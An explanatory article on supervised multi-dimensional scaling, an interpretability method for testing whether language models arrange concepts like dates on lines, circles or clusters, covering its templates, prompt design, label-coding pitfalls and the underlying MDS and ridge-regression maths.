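# Supervised multi-dimensional scaling for finding the shape of concepts in language models

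## Background: activations, probes and the shapes of concepts

Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) is a method for testing whether a language model arranges the values of a concept in a particular geometric shape. For dates in sentences, for example, the candidate shapes might include a straight line, a circle and a set of separate clusters. SMDS is part of interpretability, the area of AI research that studies what the numbers inside a trained model represent. A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt introduced it in October 2025. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method.

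Calendar dates make a good running example because they can sensibly be arranged on a line or a circle. On a timeline of a single year, 1 January and 31 December are 364 days apart, further than any other pair of dates, but on a circle of the seasons they are neighbours. The line is natural for working out which of two events in a year came first, and the circle for working out which of them fell in winter.

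### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer applies a linear projection to the list, computes something from the result and adds its output back to the list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process for the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. It calls the running total at each token, which is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, the residual stream. The residual stream at a token has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

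An activation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so taking one activation from each of 500 prompts gives a cloud of 500 points. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) works on such clouds.

Each layer contains attention heads, components that copy information from one token's residual stream to another's. In "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", the activation at "January" can carry the number 16 as well as the month, because attention heads can bring the number forward. Tiblias's group therefore reads the date at its last token.

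Single entries of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So there is little reason to expect one particular entry, such as number 1,207, to represent dates. A concept is more likely to correspond to a direction, which is a weighted mixture of many entries.

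### Concepts as directions

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than the transformer. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of an earlier kind of network, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the popularity of the modern name, "linear representation hypothesis", to a 2022 formulation in which neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. They counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

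The linear representation hypothesis is widely used but has no settled meaning. The strong form is that every feature is a direction, which is hard to defend. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* (2026) calls it almost certainly false for transformer language models, while granting that directions approximate some human-readable concepts well over a useful range. The weak form is that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that nobody can refute this, since a defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some". They would rather have each claim name its model, place in the network, feature and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of different claims. An SMDS result is at least specific in the way Lee and colleagues want, since it concerns one model, one layer,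 one token position and one set of prompts.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two ideas that earlier work had conflated under the word "linear". One is that a concept takes up a single dimension. The other is that concepts behave linearly in the mathematical sense, so that they add when they occur together and scale with their intensity. Olah thinks the mathematical property matters far more, and a concept with several dimensions can have it.

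The best-known case is the ring of weekdays that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found in two language models. The ring is linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace of the activation space, but it needs more than one dimension. Likewise, a single direction can place dates along a line, but a circle of dates needs two, with the cosine of the date's angle along one and the sine along the other. On the circle, 31 December is next to 1 January.

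Engels and colleagues give a criterion for deciding whether a circle is one two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional features that occur together. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur at the same time. Their example of independent parts is latitude and longitude. For parts that never occur together, they suggest dog breeds, each with its own axis. A circle of dates can't be split in either way. However one rotates the axes, the coordinates aren't independent, because the first fixes the second up to its sign, and they nearly always occur together, because hardly any date has a coordinate of zero.

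Olah suggests a rougher check, which is to see whether anything lies between the values. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that it has one continuous representation of the days of the week rather than seven separate ones.

### Feature manifolds

A feature manifold is the low-dimensional shape on which the activations for a concept's different values lie. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, make the idea precise by defining a feature as a set of values together with a distance between any two of them. For years of the twentieth century the distance is the plain difference. For dates a and b, numbered from 0, it is

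d(a, b) = min(|a − b|, 365 − |a − b|).

With 1 January as day 0 and 31 December as day 364, the formula gives the smaller of 364 and 1, so the distance is one day. Modell and colleagues then assume that values and their representations correspond one to one and continuously, so the shape in activation space has the same topology as the concept. An interval becomes a curve, a circle becomes a loop, and a few separate values become the same number of separate points.

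A loop can bend in many ways and still be a loop, so topology alone doesn't determine a concept's exact shape. Modell and colleagues fed the phrases "1st January" to "31st December" to an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors, then reduced the vectors to three dimensions. They got a loop, but it was too distorted for them to call it a circle without qualification. The weekday and month rings of Engels and colleagues look tidy in two dimensions, but when Modell and colleagues plotted them in three, the rings also wove up and down.

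Their explanation is that later layers read activations through linear maps, which can recover more from a curve that bends through more dimensions. A linear map can recover only the rescaled value from a straight line, but it can also recover the value's square or cube from a suitably bent curve. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) explores another possibility, that some of the extra curvature lets a model line up related concepts from different domains for comparison. Whichever is right, the bending limits what SMDS can establish. The method looks for a flat projection in which the dates form a circle, but even if it finds one, the loop may still twist a good deal in the directions the projection leaves out.

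The SMDS papers include clusters among their candidate shapes and call all of these shapes "feature manifolds", although the term fits clusters poorly. The first version of the SMDS paper acknowledged that a set of separate clusters is not strictly a manifold, at least not in the sense of a connected curve or surface along which one could move from one value to another. By the criterion of Engels and colleagues, clusters that each have their own axis are not even a single feature, because they are parts that never occur together.

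### Linear probes and ridge regression

The standard way to check whether activations contain a concept is to train a linear probe, a linear map that predicts a known property from the activation. For dates, the probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to estimate the day of the year. The researcher chooses the weights that minimize the squared errors on one set of prompts, then tests them on another. If the estimates are also accurate on the second set, the activations contain the date in a form that a linear map can extract.

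A probe may perform poorly only because the researcher coded the property badly. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small model, studied by Neel Nanda and colleagues, that was trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" were 99 per cent accurate. The model represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was.

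Day numbers can mislead in the same way, because they put 31 December and 1 January at opposite ends of the scale. If the activations formed a perfect circle of dates and contained nothing else, the best linear probe for the day number would explain 6/π², or about 61 per cent, of the variance in the labels. This is because a linear map can recover only a single sine wave from a circle, which poorly fits a number that climbs all year and then drops back to zero. Someone who saw only the 61 per cent could easily mistake the perfect circle for a noisy line. A probe with two targets, the sine and the cosine of the date's angle, would fit perfectly.

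Probes also have a great many weights. Take 500 prompts and activations with 3,000 entries. There are more unknowns than equations, so ordinary least squares can usually match the training labels exactly, even if someone has shuffled them first. Ridge regression restrains this by minimising

(sum of squared errors) + α × (sum of squared weights).

The number α sets how strongly ridge regression penalizes large weights. Among maps that fit the training prompts about equally well, ridge regression selects the one with small weights, which is less likely to depend on accidents of those prompts. This reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it, so a probe's score on its own training prompts is still nearly worthless as evidence.

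Even a good score on new prompts shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it to produce an answer. Lee and colleagues think the literature too often conflates the two. Determining whether the model uses the information requires interventions on the activations.

### What PCA, LDA and PLS find

Before SMDS, researchers mostly used three techniques to reduce activations to two or three dimensions so they could see the shape of a concept.

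Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most, without using the labels. If the prompts differ mainly in the date, a circle of dates may well appear in the first few components. But prompts usually differ in other ways too, such as who did what, and PCA will miss the circle if those differences account for more of the variance.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the labels, but only as category names. It finds directions that separate the categories relative to the spread within each one. This makes it good at exposing clusters, but it has no way to represent order. It treats the twelve months as twelve unrelated groups, and nothing in the procedure makes January closer to February than to July.

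Partial least squares (PLS) finds the directions that covary most strongly with a numerical label. If the label is the day of the year, PLS fits a line with early January at one end and late December at the other. It can find a circle only if someone first recodes the dates, for instance as sines and cosines.

Tiblias and colleagues ran PCA, LDA and PLS on calendar dates alongside SMDS, and only SMDS produced a clear circle. This proves little, because they gave SMDS the circle as its hypothesis and gave PLS no such help. Their better argument is that the other techniques don't measure whether the dates fit a circle better than a line. PCA gives a share of variance, LDA a degree of separation between classes, and PLS a covariance with whatever label the researcher supplied. The accuracy of an ordinary probe doesn't measure it either, as the 61 per cent case shows. To compare the two shapes,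 a researcher needs to measure the same thing for both, such as how much the distances between the projected points differ from the distances expected for each shape.

### SMDS in outline, and its change of title

In SMDS, the researcher chooses a shape and uses only the labels to compute how far apart each pair of prompts should be. Classical multi-dimensional scaling turns these ideal distances into coordinates, and ridge regression finds a linear map from the activations to those coordinates. The researcher then evaluates the map on held-out prompts with a score based on stress, which measures the mismatch between actual and ideal distances, and repeats the procedure for the other shapes to compare their scores.

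The October 2025 version of the paper was titled *Shape Happens*, with a subtitle about the automatic discovery of feature manifolds. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) published a revised version in February 2026, whose title refers to "hypothesis-driven" analysis instead. The new title is more accurate because SMDS scores only the shapes that a researcher specifies, of which there were seven in the main study. If dates actually lay on a shape outside those seven, such as a figure of eight, one of the seven would still rank first, and the only warning would be its mediocre score. The revised paper also warns that picking a single best shape can be hard because the scores are often close, and it uses statistical tests to separate them.

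UKP Lab still describes its Python package for the method, *Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, as offering template shapes "to discover manifolds of various shape". The word "discover" is partly justified, because Tiblias and colleagues tried every shape on their list at every layer without deciding beforehand which shape belonged to which concept. A search like that can find a surprising match between a concept and a shape, but only if the shape is on the list.

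## Preparing the prompts, labels and candidate shapes

Before fitting SMDS, a researcher has to write prompts, decide where in the model to read the activations, turn each value of the concept into a number, and list the shapes to compare. A poor choice here can favour one shape over another regardless of what the model does.

### Prompts about three people

Tiblias and colleagues built all their datasets about time on one pattern. Three sentences describe three people doing the same thing at different times, and an unfinished last sentence asks for one of the names. A date prompt made to their pattern looks like this:

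> Luke took a bus on the 2nd of February. Anna took a bus on the 16th of January. Maria took a bus on the 27th of January. The first person that took a bus was

The correct continuation is "Anna". A prompt's label is the date that belongs to the correct answer, so this prompt is labelled 16 January. The fit does not use the other two dates.

There are five main datasets and three variants, which keep the same kind of context but ask a different question.

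| Dataset | Time expressions | Question |
|---|---|---|
| `date` | days of the year | who did it first |
| `duration` | a start date and a length, from 1 day to 4 years | whose activity ends first |
| `notable` | births on the day of a known event, 1900 to 2000 | who is oldest |
| `periodic` | frequencies, from daily to every 6 years | who does it more often |
| `time_of_day` | clock times on the quarter hour, plus the current time | who did it last |
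| `date_season` | as in `date` | who did it in a given season |
| `date_temperature` | as in `date` | who did it in a warm (or cold) month |
| `time_of_day_phase` | clock times on the quarter hour | who does it in the morning, evening and so on |

The `date` set has 1,992 prompts, `duration` and `time_of_day` have 3,000 each, and `notable` and the three variants have 2,000 each. Names, actions and times vary at random, but the prompts exclude implausible combinations, such as taking a shower once a year. Every name is a single token in every model. The prompts also exclude vague phrases such as "later" or "next week" because they have no exact label.

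The questions require different things of the model. In `notable`, the phrase "the day Pius X became Pope" contains no year, so the model has to recall one. In `time_of_day`, the model has to reason across midnight. One prompt sets the current time at 2:58 and has people watching a film at 23:15, 11:45 and 7:15. The right answer is the person who watched at 23:15, less than four hours earlier, although 7:15 is the closest to 2:58 on a line from midnight to midnight. The `date` question doesn't require the model to treat dates as circular in this way.

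To show that their prompts vary enough, Tiblias and colleagues measured the prompts' similarity with BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's embeddings. Random pairs of `date` prompts averaged 0.82, compared with 0.96 for Engels and colleagues' weekday and month prompts. Lower similarity makes it less likely that a shape reflects one particular name or action. But the sentence frame never changes within a dataset, and dates in the printed examples always appear in the style "the 16th of January", so a shape could still depend on that wording.

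The labels also depend on the researchers' judgement. In one `date_season` prompt, the correct answer for who mowed the lawn in autumn is the person who did it on 8 December, and the other two dates are in April and June. The season labels evidently change at the solstices and equinoxes, so a reader who counts December as winter would find no right answer. In a `date_temperature` prompt, the question is who came back in a warm month, and the choices are 12 February, 21 March and 19 October. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are based on a northern country with a temperate or continental climate.

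Taking the label from the right answer can also skew the label distribution. If the three dates in a prompt were independent and uniform over the year, the earliest would fall in October, November or December in only about one prompt in 60. A set of 500 examples would then have about eight labels from the last quarter of the year, which is weak evidence for any claim about how the year closes into a loop. But in both `date` prompts that Tiblias and colleagues print as additional examples, the three dates lie within a month of each other. This suggests that they drew the dates close together, which would spread the earliest ones much more evenly. Anyone reusing the design can check for skew by plotting the labels before fitting.

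### Models and the 500 examples

The main experiments used three open-weight models: Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from Alibaba, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from Meta and gemma-2-2b-it from Google. The number before the "B" is the approximate number of parameters in billions. All three are instruction-tuned, which means they were trained further to follow requests, and Tiblias and colleagues compared each with its base version, which lacks that training. They also ran the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. To fit these on their hardware, they used 4-bit quantization, which rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. Comparisons across model sizes therefore include any effect of the rounding on the activations as well as the effect of size.

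For each model and task, they kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. They required at least 500 of these and used no more than 500 in the search for shapes, so that every fit had the same amount of data. The accuracies they report don't all agree with the 500-prompt minimum. Llama-3.1-8B answered 9 per cent of `duration` prompts correctly, about 270 out of 3,000, so they either generated more prompts for that model or relaxed the minimum.

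Keeping only correct answers is meant to select cases in which the model did the reasoning, but it does this poorly when accuracy is low. A model that guesses among the three names is right a third of the time, and only the instruction-tuned Llama models did better than chance. For Qwen and Gemma, many of the 500 "correct" examples may be lucky guesses. These models' activations may still represent dates well, but passing the filter is no evidence that the model used the date.

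### Which token and which layer

Tiblias and colleagues read activations at three positions. The expression token is the last token of the date or time phrase, such as "January". The last prompt token is the end of the unfinished sentence, such as "was". The answer token is the name the model then generates.

The position matters because, in these models, the activation at a token can depend on earlier tokens but never on later ones. The question comes after the expression token, so if a `date` prompt and a `date_season` prompt have the same context, their activations at that token are identical. The question can affect the shape only at later tokens.

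At the last prompt token, the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to produce a name. The name alone would be enough to answer, so the activations at this token don't strictly need to encode the date. If the dates still form a shape in these activations, the model has carried them forward from earlier in the prompt. At the answer token, the residual stream starts from the embedding of the name, so any information about the date has to come from the context.

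How the tokenizer splits a phrase also affects what the expression token contains. A time such as 19:37 splits into hour, colon and minutes, so the expression token holds the minutes. It also holds the hour only if attention heads have copied it there. In many prompts, the hour alone determines the answer.

UKP Lab's *Hour Manifold Discovery Experiment*, a notebook that applies SMDS to the hours of the day in the small model GPT-2, shows how easily code can select the wrong token. Its code selects the first token in each sentence that contains "am", "pm", a colon, "clock", "morning", "afternoon" or "evening". In "3 o'clock in the afternoon" it selects "clock", before the model has processed "afternoon", so 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. are indistinguishable. About a quarter of the notebook's prompts use this format. The code also selects the "am" in "exam", "program" and "William", which all come before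 the time.

The notebook's output supports this. The largest entry in the activations is exactly 2875.865 in all five randomly generated datasets, as expected if the code sometimes takes the activation at "William" at the start of a sentence, where it can't depend on anything that follows. Those activations contain no information about the hour, which weakens the evidence for any shape the notebook finds.

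The layer matters too. In the first layers, an activation mostly reflects the word itself and its near neighbours, while in later layers it can include more information from the rest of the prompt. Information can also fade at one token as it spreads to others. There is no standard layer to examine. In one test on durations, the best fit was at layer 20 in Llama-3.2-3B and at layer 2 in the Qwen and Gemma models. Tiblias and colleagues therefore fitted every layer. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers, so with three positions and seven shapes, a single dataset gives 588 combinations to fit.

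### The seven templates

A template is a formula for the ideal distance between any two labels, a and b. Tiblias and colleagues rescale labels to run from 0 to 1, so that 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1. In the table below, δ stands for |a − b|, λ for |log a − log b|, and M for the largest label.

| Template | Ideal distance | What it means for the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | δ | Equal differences are equally far apart anywhere on the scale |
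| Log-linear | λ | Equal ratios are equally far apart, so 1 day is as far from 2 days as 1 year is from 2 years |
| Semicircular | 2 sin(πδ/2) | Values keep their order, but the scale bends, which brings its ends closer together |
| Log-semicircular | 2 sin(πλ/2) | The same bend, on a scale of ratios |
| Circular | 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) | Values run round a loop, and the end of the scale meets the start |
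| Discrete circular | min(δ, M + 1 − δ) | Values are numbered steps on a loop, and distance is the number of steps between them |
| Cluster | 0 if a = b, otherwise 1 | Values are the same or different, with no order |

The sines appear because two points on a circle of radius 1, separated by a fraction f of the circumference, are a straight-line distance of 2 sin(πf) apart. The circular template spreads the scale over the whole circumference, and the semicircular template spreads it over half. The discrete circular template uses the distance along the loop instead, so opposite points are further apart, relative to neighbouring points, than on the circular template.

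Tiblias and colleagues took their candidate shapes from earlier work, which had reported rings of weekdays and months, numbers on a logarithmic scale, a U-shaped curve for the years of the twentieth century, and categories at the corners of a many-sided solid. They class the semicircle with the linear shapes because it has two ends and a clear order.

Three dates show how much the templates differ. In a 365-day year, 1 April is day 90 counting from 0, so its label is 90/364, or about 0.247.

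| Template | 1 January to 1 April | 1 April to 31 December | 1 January to 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.247 | 0.753 | 1 |
| Semicircular | 0.757 | 1.851 | 2 |
| Circular | 1.402 | 1.402 | 0 |
| Cluster | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the proportions within a row matter, because scaling a whole template doesn't change its score. On the line, 1 April is three times as far from the end of the year as from the start, while on the circle it is equally far from both. The semicircle puts the three distances in the same order as the line does, but its longest distance is only 2.6 times its shortest, compared with four times on the line. Because the two shapes are this similar, they can be hard to tell apart with noisy activations.

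Like LDA, the cluster template ignores order. That is reasonable for four seasons but strange for 365 dates, which also couldn't all be equally far apart in three dimensions.

The linear formula also works for labels made of more than one number if δ is the straight-line distance between the labels. Tiblias and colleagues used this to test `duration` prompts with the length and the start date as a joint label.

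### How label coding can break a template

The zero in the circular row above is a small mistake, because New Year's Eve and New Year's Day should be one day apart on the circle. Rescaling the labels makes the last date exactly 1, which the circular formula treats as the same point as 0. Dividing the day number by 365 instead of 364 would fix this for a 365-day year.

An error of one day hardly matters for dates, but the same kind of error matters when there are fewer values. If four seasons have the labels 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the circular template puts the first and last seasons at the same point, leaving a triangle. If there are only two values, labelled 0 and 1, the whole circle shrinks to a point.

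This probably happened with `date_temperature`, which has only the values warm and cold. In the bootstrap results, which come from repeated fits on resampled data, a higher score means a better fit. The circular template scores 0.000, with a standard error of 0.000, in all seven models. Within each model, the other six templates have the same score to three decimal places, such as 5.703 in Llama-3.1-8B.

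Tiblias and colleagues attribute the unreliable scores to the fact that two clusters have no order, so any shape can fit them. This explains the ties, because two values have only one distance between them, and all templates that make it larger than zero differ only in size. It doesn't explain the score of 0.000. If warm and cold have the labels 0 and 1, their circular distance is 2 sin(π × min(1, 0)), which is 0. With no distance to fit, the stress formula, which divides by the sum of squared ideal distances, becomes zero over zero. The 0.000 appears to be what the program returns in that case.

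The example code in UKP Lab's *Defining a Custom Shape* uses the same formula and would also place labels 0 and 1 at distance zero. But that code belongs to the software package, and the paper's experiments may have used something different. The explanation is therefore an inference until someone checks the experiment code. Either way, Tiblias and colleagues recommend simpler probes for concepts with two values.

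The discrete circular template avoids the problem where the last value meets the first, because its M + 1 includes the step between them. But it only works with whole-number labels from 0 to M. With labels between 0 and 1, M is 1 and 2 − δ is never smaller than δ, so the formula becomes the linear one without warning. Tiblias and colleagues report clearly different scores for the two templates on `date`, so they presumably kept whole-number labels for the circular one.

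Comparing candidate shapes can be unfair if their labels are coded differently. The GPT-2 notebook divides the hour by 24 to place hours on its more exotic curves, which is correct for a 24-hour cycle. For the plain circle, it uses a switch that normalizes the labels. If the switch stretches the hours 0 to 23 to span 0 to 1, as in the paper's coding of dates, then 11 p.m. and midnight coincide on the circle but not on the exotic curves, which puts the circle at a disadvantage.

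The smallest label on the rescaled range is 0, whose logarithm is undefined, yet the log-linear template has ordinary scores on every dataset. The code must use another coding or adjust the labels before taking logarithms, for instance by adding a constant, and the size of that constant changes the shape. If one adds 1 to every label, half the length of the template covers the lowest 41 per cent of the label range, which is only mildly different from a straight line. If one adds 0.001, half the length covers the lowest 3 per cent. Both would appear in a results table as "log-linear". The log-semicircular formula also requires the logarithms to span at most 1, because over a wider span the sine starts to fall again and distant values come out too close together.

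The choice of values can bias the result even when the formula is sound. More than half of the lengths that Tiblias and colleagues list for `duration` are a month or shorter, while the longest is four years. Those short lengths all fall in the first 2 per cent of the line on the linear template, but they spread over nearly half of it on a logarithmic scale starting at one day. A model that merely kept the listed lengths in order, at roughly equal intervals, would therefore appear to compress time logarithmically.

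Tiblias and colleagues recognize that the compression they found may be an artefact of the dataset, because their labels are logarithmically spaced. Durations at equal intervals, such as 100, 200 and 300 days up to four years, would give a fairer test. The shape would then look logarithmic if the model compressed long durations and linear if it kept only their order.

### More shapes, and coordinates instead of distances

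The seven templates were only a starting point. UKP Lab's *Available shapes* lists 13 built-in shapes for the `smds` package, including all of the seven except log-semicircular. The additions are:

- a spiral, which suits a cycle that also moves forward, such as dates over several years
- a chain, which links each value only to its neighbours
- a hierarchy, for concepts that branch like a family tree
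- a sphere and a cylinder, which Tiblias and colleagues tried on cities
- a geodesic shape, which measures distance along a curved surface rather than straight through it
- a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside, for which it is hard to think of an everyday concept.

UKP Lab's description of release 1.6.6 also credits contributors with three shapes missing from that list. A torus would suit two cycles at once, such as the hour of the day and the day of the week. A polytope is a solid with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. In the graph geodesic shape, the distance between two values is the length of the shortest route between them through a network, which could be useful for stations on a railway map.

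Unlike the other shapes, the chain leaves some distances undefined. According to UKP Lab's *SMDS by Shape Wizards*, the package then falls back on a general numerical solver, which can be slow on large datasets.

A researcher who wants a shape outside the catalogue can write a new distance formula, but it is often easier to supply coordinates. A figure of eight can be written with one simple equation for each coordinate, but its distance formula would be clumsy. Tiblias and colleagues point out that if the ideal position of every label is already known, there is no need to compute distances and turn them back into positions. Supplying coordinates is also better when the hypothesis includes the exact bends of a curve, because the conversion from distances may only approximate them.

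The package has a "user_provided" option for this, which overrides any shape chosen by name. The documentation is inconsistent about what input this option takes. UKP Lab's *How to use SMDS by Shape Wizards* specifies a matrix of distances, whereas the GPT-2 notebook uses points on a curve and a function that assigns each hour to one of them.

Mistakes in a candidate shape's coordinates are easy to miss. One hypothesis in the notebook is that GPT-2 arranges the times of day in a figure of eight, with one loop for the hours before noon, another for the hours after, and a crossing at midnight. But in two of the notebook's three versions of this shape, the equations put 6:00 and 18:00 at the crossing and midnight at the far tip of a loop, so the loops separate day from night instead of morning from afternoon.

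The notebook's path on a torus has a similar fault. It is supposed to represent shorter cycles nested within the daily one, but the code winds it around the tube only once per day, so the path is a bent loop with a single cycle. A good score for it would be weak evidence of nested cycles, since a distorted circle of hours could produce the same result.

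## Computing the embedding

Once the labels and the template are chosen, the remaining steps of SMDS are classical multi-dimensional scaling and ridge regression. Both have exact solutions, so a single fit takes little compute. Tiblias and colleagues could therefore fit more than sixty thousand shapes for their study.

### From distances to coordinates

SMDS first squares the template's distances and puts them in a table D, with one row and one column for each of the n prompts. Prompts with the same label are at distance zero, so they get the same target position.

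Distances alone don't determine positions, because one could shift or rotate the whole arrangement without changing any of them. Classical MDS removes the first ambiguity by placing the average of all the points at the origin. It can then convert distances into inner products. The inner product of two points, yᵢ·yⱼ, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and it is related to their distance by

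‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² = ‖yᵢ‖² + ‖yⱼ‖² − 2 yᵢ·yⱼ.

The first two terms on the right each depend on only one of the points. To remove them, one subtracts from each entry of D the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds back the average of the whole table. That leaves −2 times the inner product, and multiplying by −½ gives the inner product itself. In matrix form, this double centring is

B = −½HDH, with H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ,

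where I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones and H is the matrix that subtracts averages. The full derivation is in a tutorial by Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2020), *Multidimensional Scaling, Sammon Mapping, and Isomap*.

An eigendecomposition, B = VΛVᵀ, then splits B into separate dimensions. Each column of V is a pattern of values across the prompts, and the matching eigenvalue in Λ measures how far the points spread out along that dimension. Multiplying a pattern by the square root of its eigenvalue gives one coordinate for every prompt. SMDS keeps the m dimensions with the largest eigenvalues:

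Y = VₘΛₘ^½.

If the template's distances are straight-line distances between points in m dimensions or fewer, the rows of Y reproduce them exactly. Ghojogh and colleagues prove that classical MDS on the straight-line distances between data points gives the same result as PCA. For a template like the circle, this part of SMDS is therefore PCA on the ideal shape instead of on the activations.

The second ambiguity, rotation, remains. A circle of evenly spread dates has two equal eigenvalues, and any rotation or reflection of the two coordinates is an equally good solution. The position of January in an SMDS plot and the direction in which the months run are therefore arbitrary.

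### Four seasons by hand

Take one prompt for each season and give the seasons the labels 0, ¼, ½ and ¾, so that they are evenly spaced around the loop. On the circular template, neighbouring seasons are √2 apart and opposite seasons are 2 apart. The winter row of D is therefore 0, 2, 4, 2. Every row, every column and the whole table average 2, so double centring subtracts 2 from each entry, and multiplying by −½ gives B:

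| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of this table are 2, 2, 0 and 0. The first pattern contrasts winter with summer and the second contrasts spring with autumn. After scaling, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). These are the corners of a square on a circle of radius 1.

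The same steps give different results for two other templates:

| Template | Neighbours | Opposites | Eigenvalues of B | Exact layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | √2 | 2 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | Square |
| Cluster | 1 | 1 | ½, ½, ½, 0 | Regular tetrahedron |
| Discrete circular | 1 | 2 | 2, 2, 0, −1 | None |

A regular tetrahedron is a pyramid with four identical triangular faces. It needs three dimensions, and all its corners are the same distance apart.

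The discrete circle has a negative eigenvalue, which would require a coordinate whose squares add up to less than zero. Damrich and Kobak (2026) explain in *Stochastic Non-Metric MDS for Noisy High-Dimensional Data* that this means no set of points has those distances, in any number of dimensions. For example, with four seasons, spring is 1 from both winter and summer, which are 2 apart, so spring must lie exactly halfway between them. Autumn must lie at the same point for the same reason, but the template requires spring and autumn to be 2 apart.

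### An error built into the discrete circle

If SMDS keeps only the dimensions with positive eigenvalues, the discrete circle gets the same target as the circle, a square with sides of √2 and diagonals of 2. The diagonals are right, but each side is about 1.41 long when it should be 1. With equal numbers of prompts per season, activations that landed exactly on the target would have a stress of

4 × (√2 − 1)² / (4 × 1² + 2 × 2²) ≈ 0.057,

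which is a fit score of about 2.86.

Tiblias and colleagues don't give this figure, which is calculated from their formulas, but their results are close to it. Two of the tasks in their bootstrap results, `date_season` and `time_of_day_phase`, have four categories. The discrete circular template scores between 2.83 and 3.05 on both tasks in all seven models. The other six templates score between 5.9 and 8.4.

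Scores above 2.86 are possible. A square with a radius of 0.854 would spread the error over sides and diagonals and score 3.55, the highest score possible for four points. Classical MDS gives a larger square as the target because it matches inner products, not distances, so small departures from the target can improve the score. Ridge regression tends to pull points slightly towards the centre, and a square 2 per cent smaller than the target scores 3.0. This may be why some of the reported scores are above 2.86. Unequal numbers of prompts per season could also move the scores slightly up or down.

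So the discrete circle scores low on seasons because of the template, and the low score isn't evidence against the models arranging the seasons in a loop.

### From activations to coordinates

Let X be the table of activations, with one row per prompt and d columns, after subtracting the average of each column. The columns of Y already average zero because of the double centring. Ridge regression gives the map

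W = YᵀX(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹,

and Tiblias and colleagues set α to 0.1 throughout. To project a new activation, one subtracts the training average and multiplies by W. With three dimensions and activations of 3,000 entries, W contains 9,000 weights.

Without the αI term, this is an ordinary linear probe with several targets, as Tiblias and colleagues point out. For the circular template, the targets are the cosine and sine of the date's angle, up to a rotation and a shift. Engels and colleagues had already used circular probes. SMDS adds a way to produce the targets from a distance formula, so a researcher can build a probe for a shape without first working out its coordinates.

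The penalty is practically necessary in this setting, because XᵀX has no inverse when activations have more entries than there are prompts. Tiblias and colleagues present it as an optional way to make the map more robust.

A small example shows what the regression does. Suppose the season affects only two entries of the activation. Winter prompts have 2 in the first entry and summer prompts have −2, while spring prompts have 0.1 in the second entry and autumn prompts have −0.1. The four seasons form a diamond 20 times as long as it is wide. With 125 prompts per season, the calculation for each entry is:

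| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| XᵀX | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| YᵀX | 500 | 25 |
| Weight in W | 500 / 1,000.1 ≈ 0.50 | 25 / 2.6 ≈ 9.6 |
| Projected positions | ±1.00 | ±0.96 |

The map halves the first entry and multiplies the second by nearly ten, which turns the thin diamond into almost a square. Without the penalty, it would be an exact square.

The example also shows that the effect of α = 0.1 depends on the scale of the activations. If the second entry had been only ±0.01, the same penalty would have put spring and autumn at ±0.20, making the projected shape much more like a line. Activations differ in scale between models and between layers of the same model, so a fixed α constrains some fits more than others unless the code rescales the activations first.

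### The stated loss and the one SMDS minimizes

Tiblias and colleagues define the goal of SMDS as choosing W to minimize

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²,

summed over all pairs of prompts. Here xᵢ and xⱼ are activations, yᵢ and yⱼ are labels, and d is the template's distance. This loss contains the fourth power of W and has no simple solution, so minimizing it directly is expensive. They rewrite the problem as one of matching inner products, note that the projected activations should then be close to Y, and solve the regression onto Y as a proxy.

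If the activations can reproduce an exact template perfectly, the proxy makes no difference, because the same map reduces every error measure to zero. When the fit is imperfect, the choice of measure matters. The stated loss compares squared distances, the regression compares coordinates, and the stress that Tiblias and colleagues use for scoring compares unsquared distances. These measures weight errors differently, so another map may well have lower stress than the one SMDS finds.

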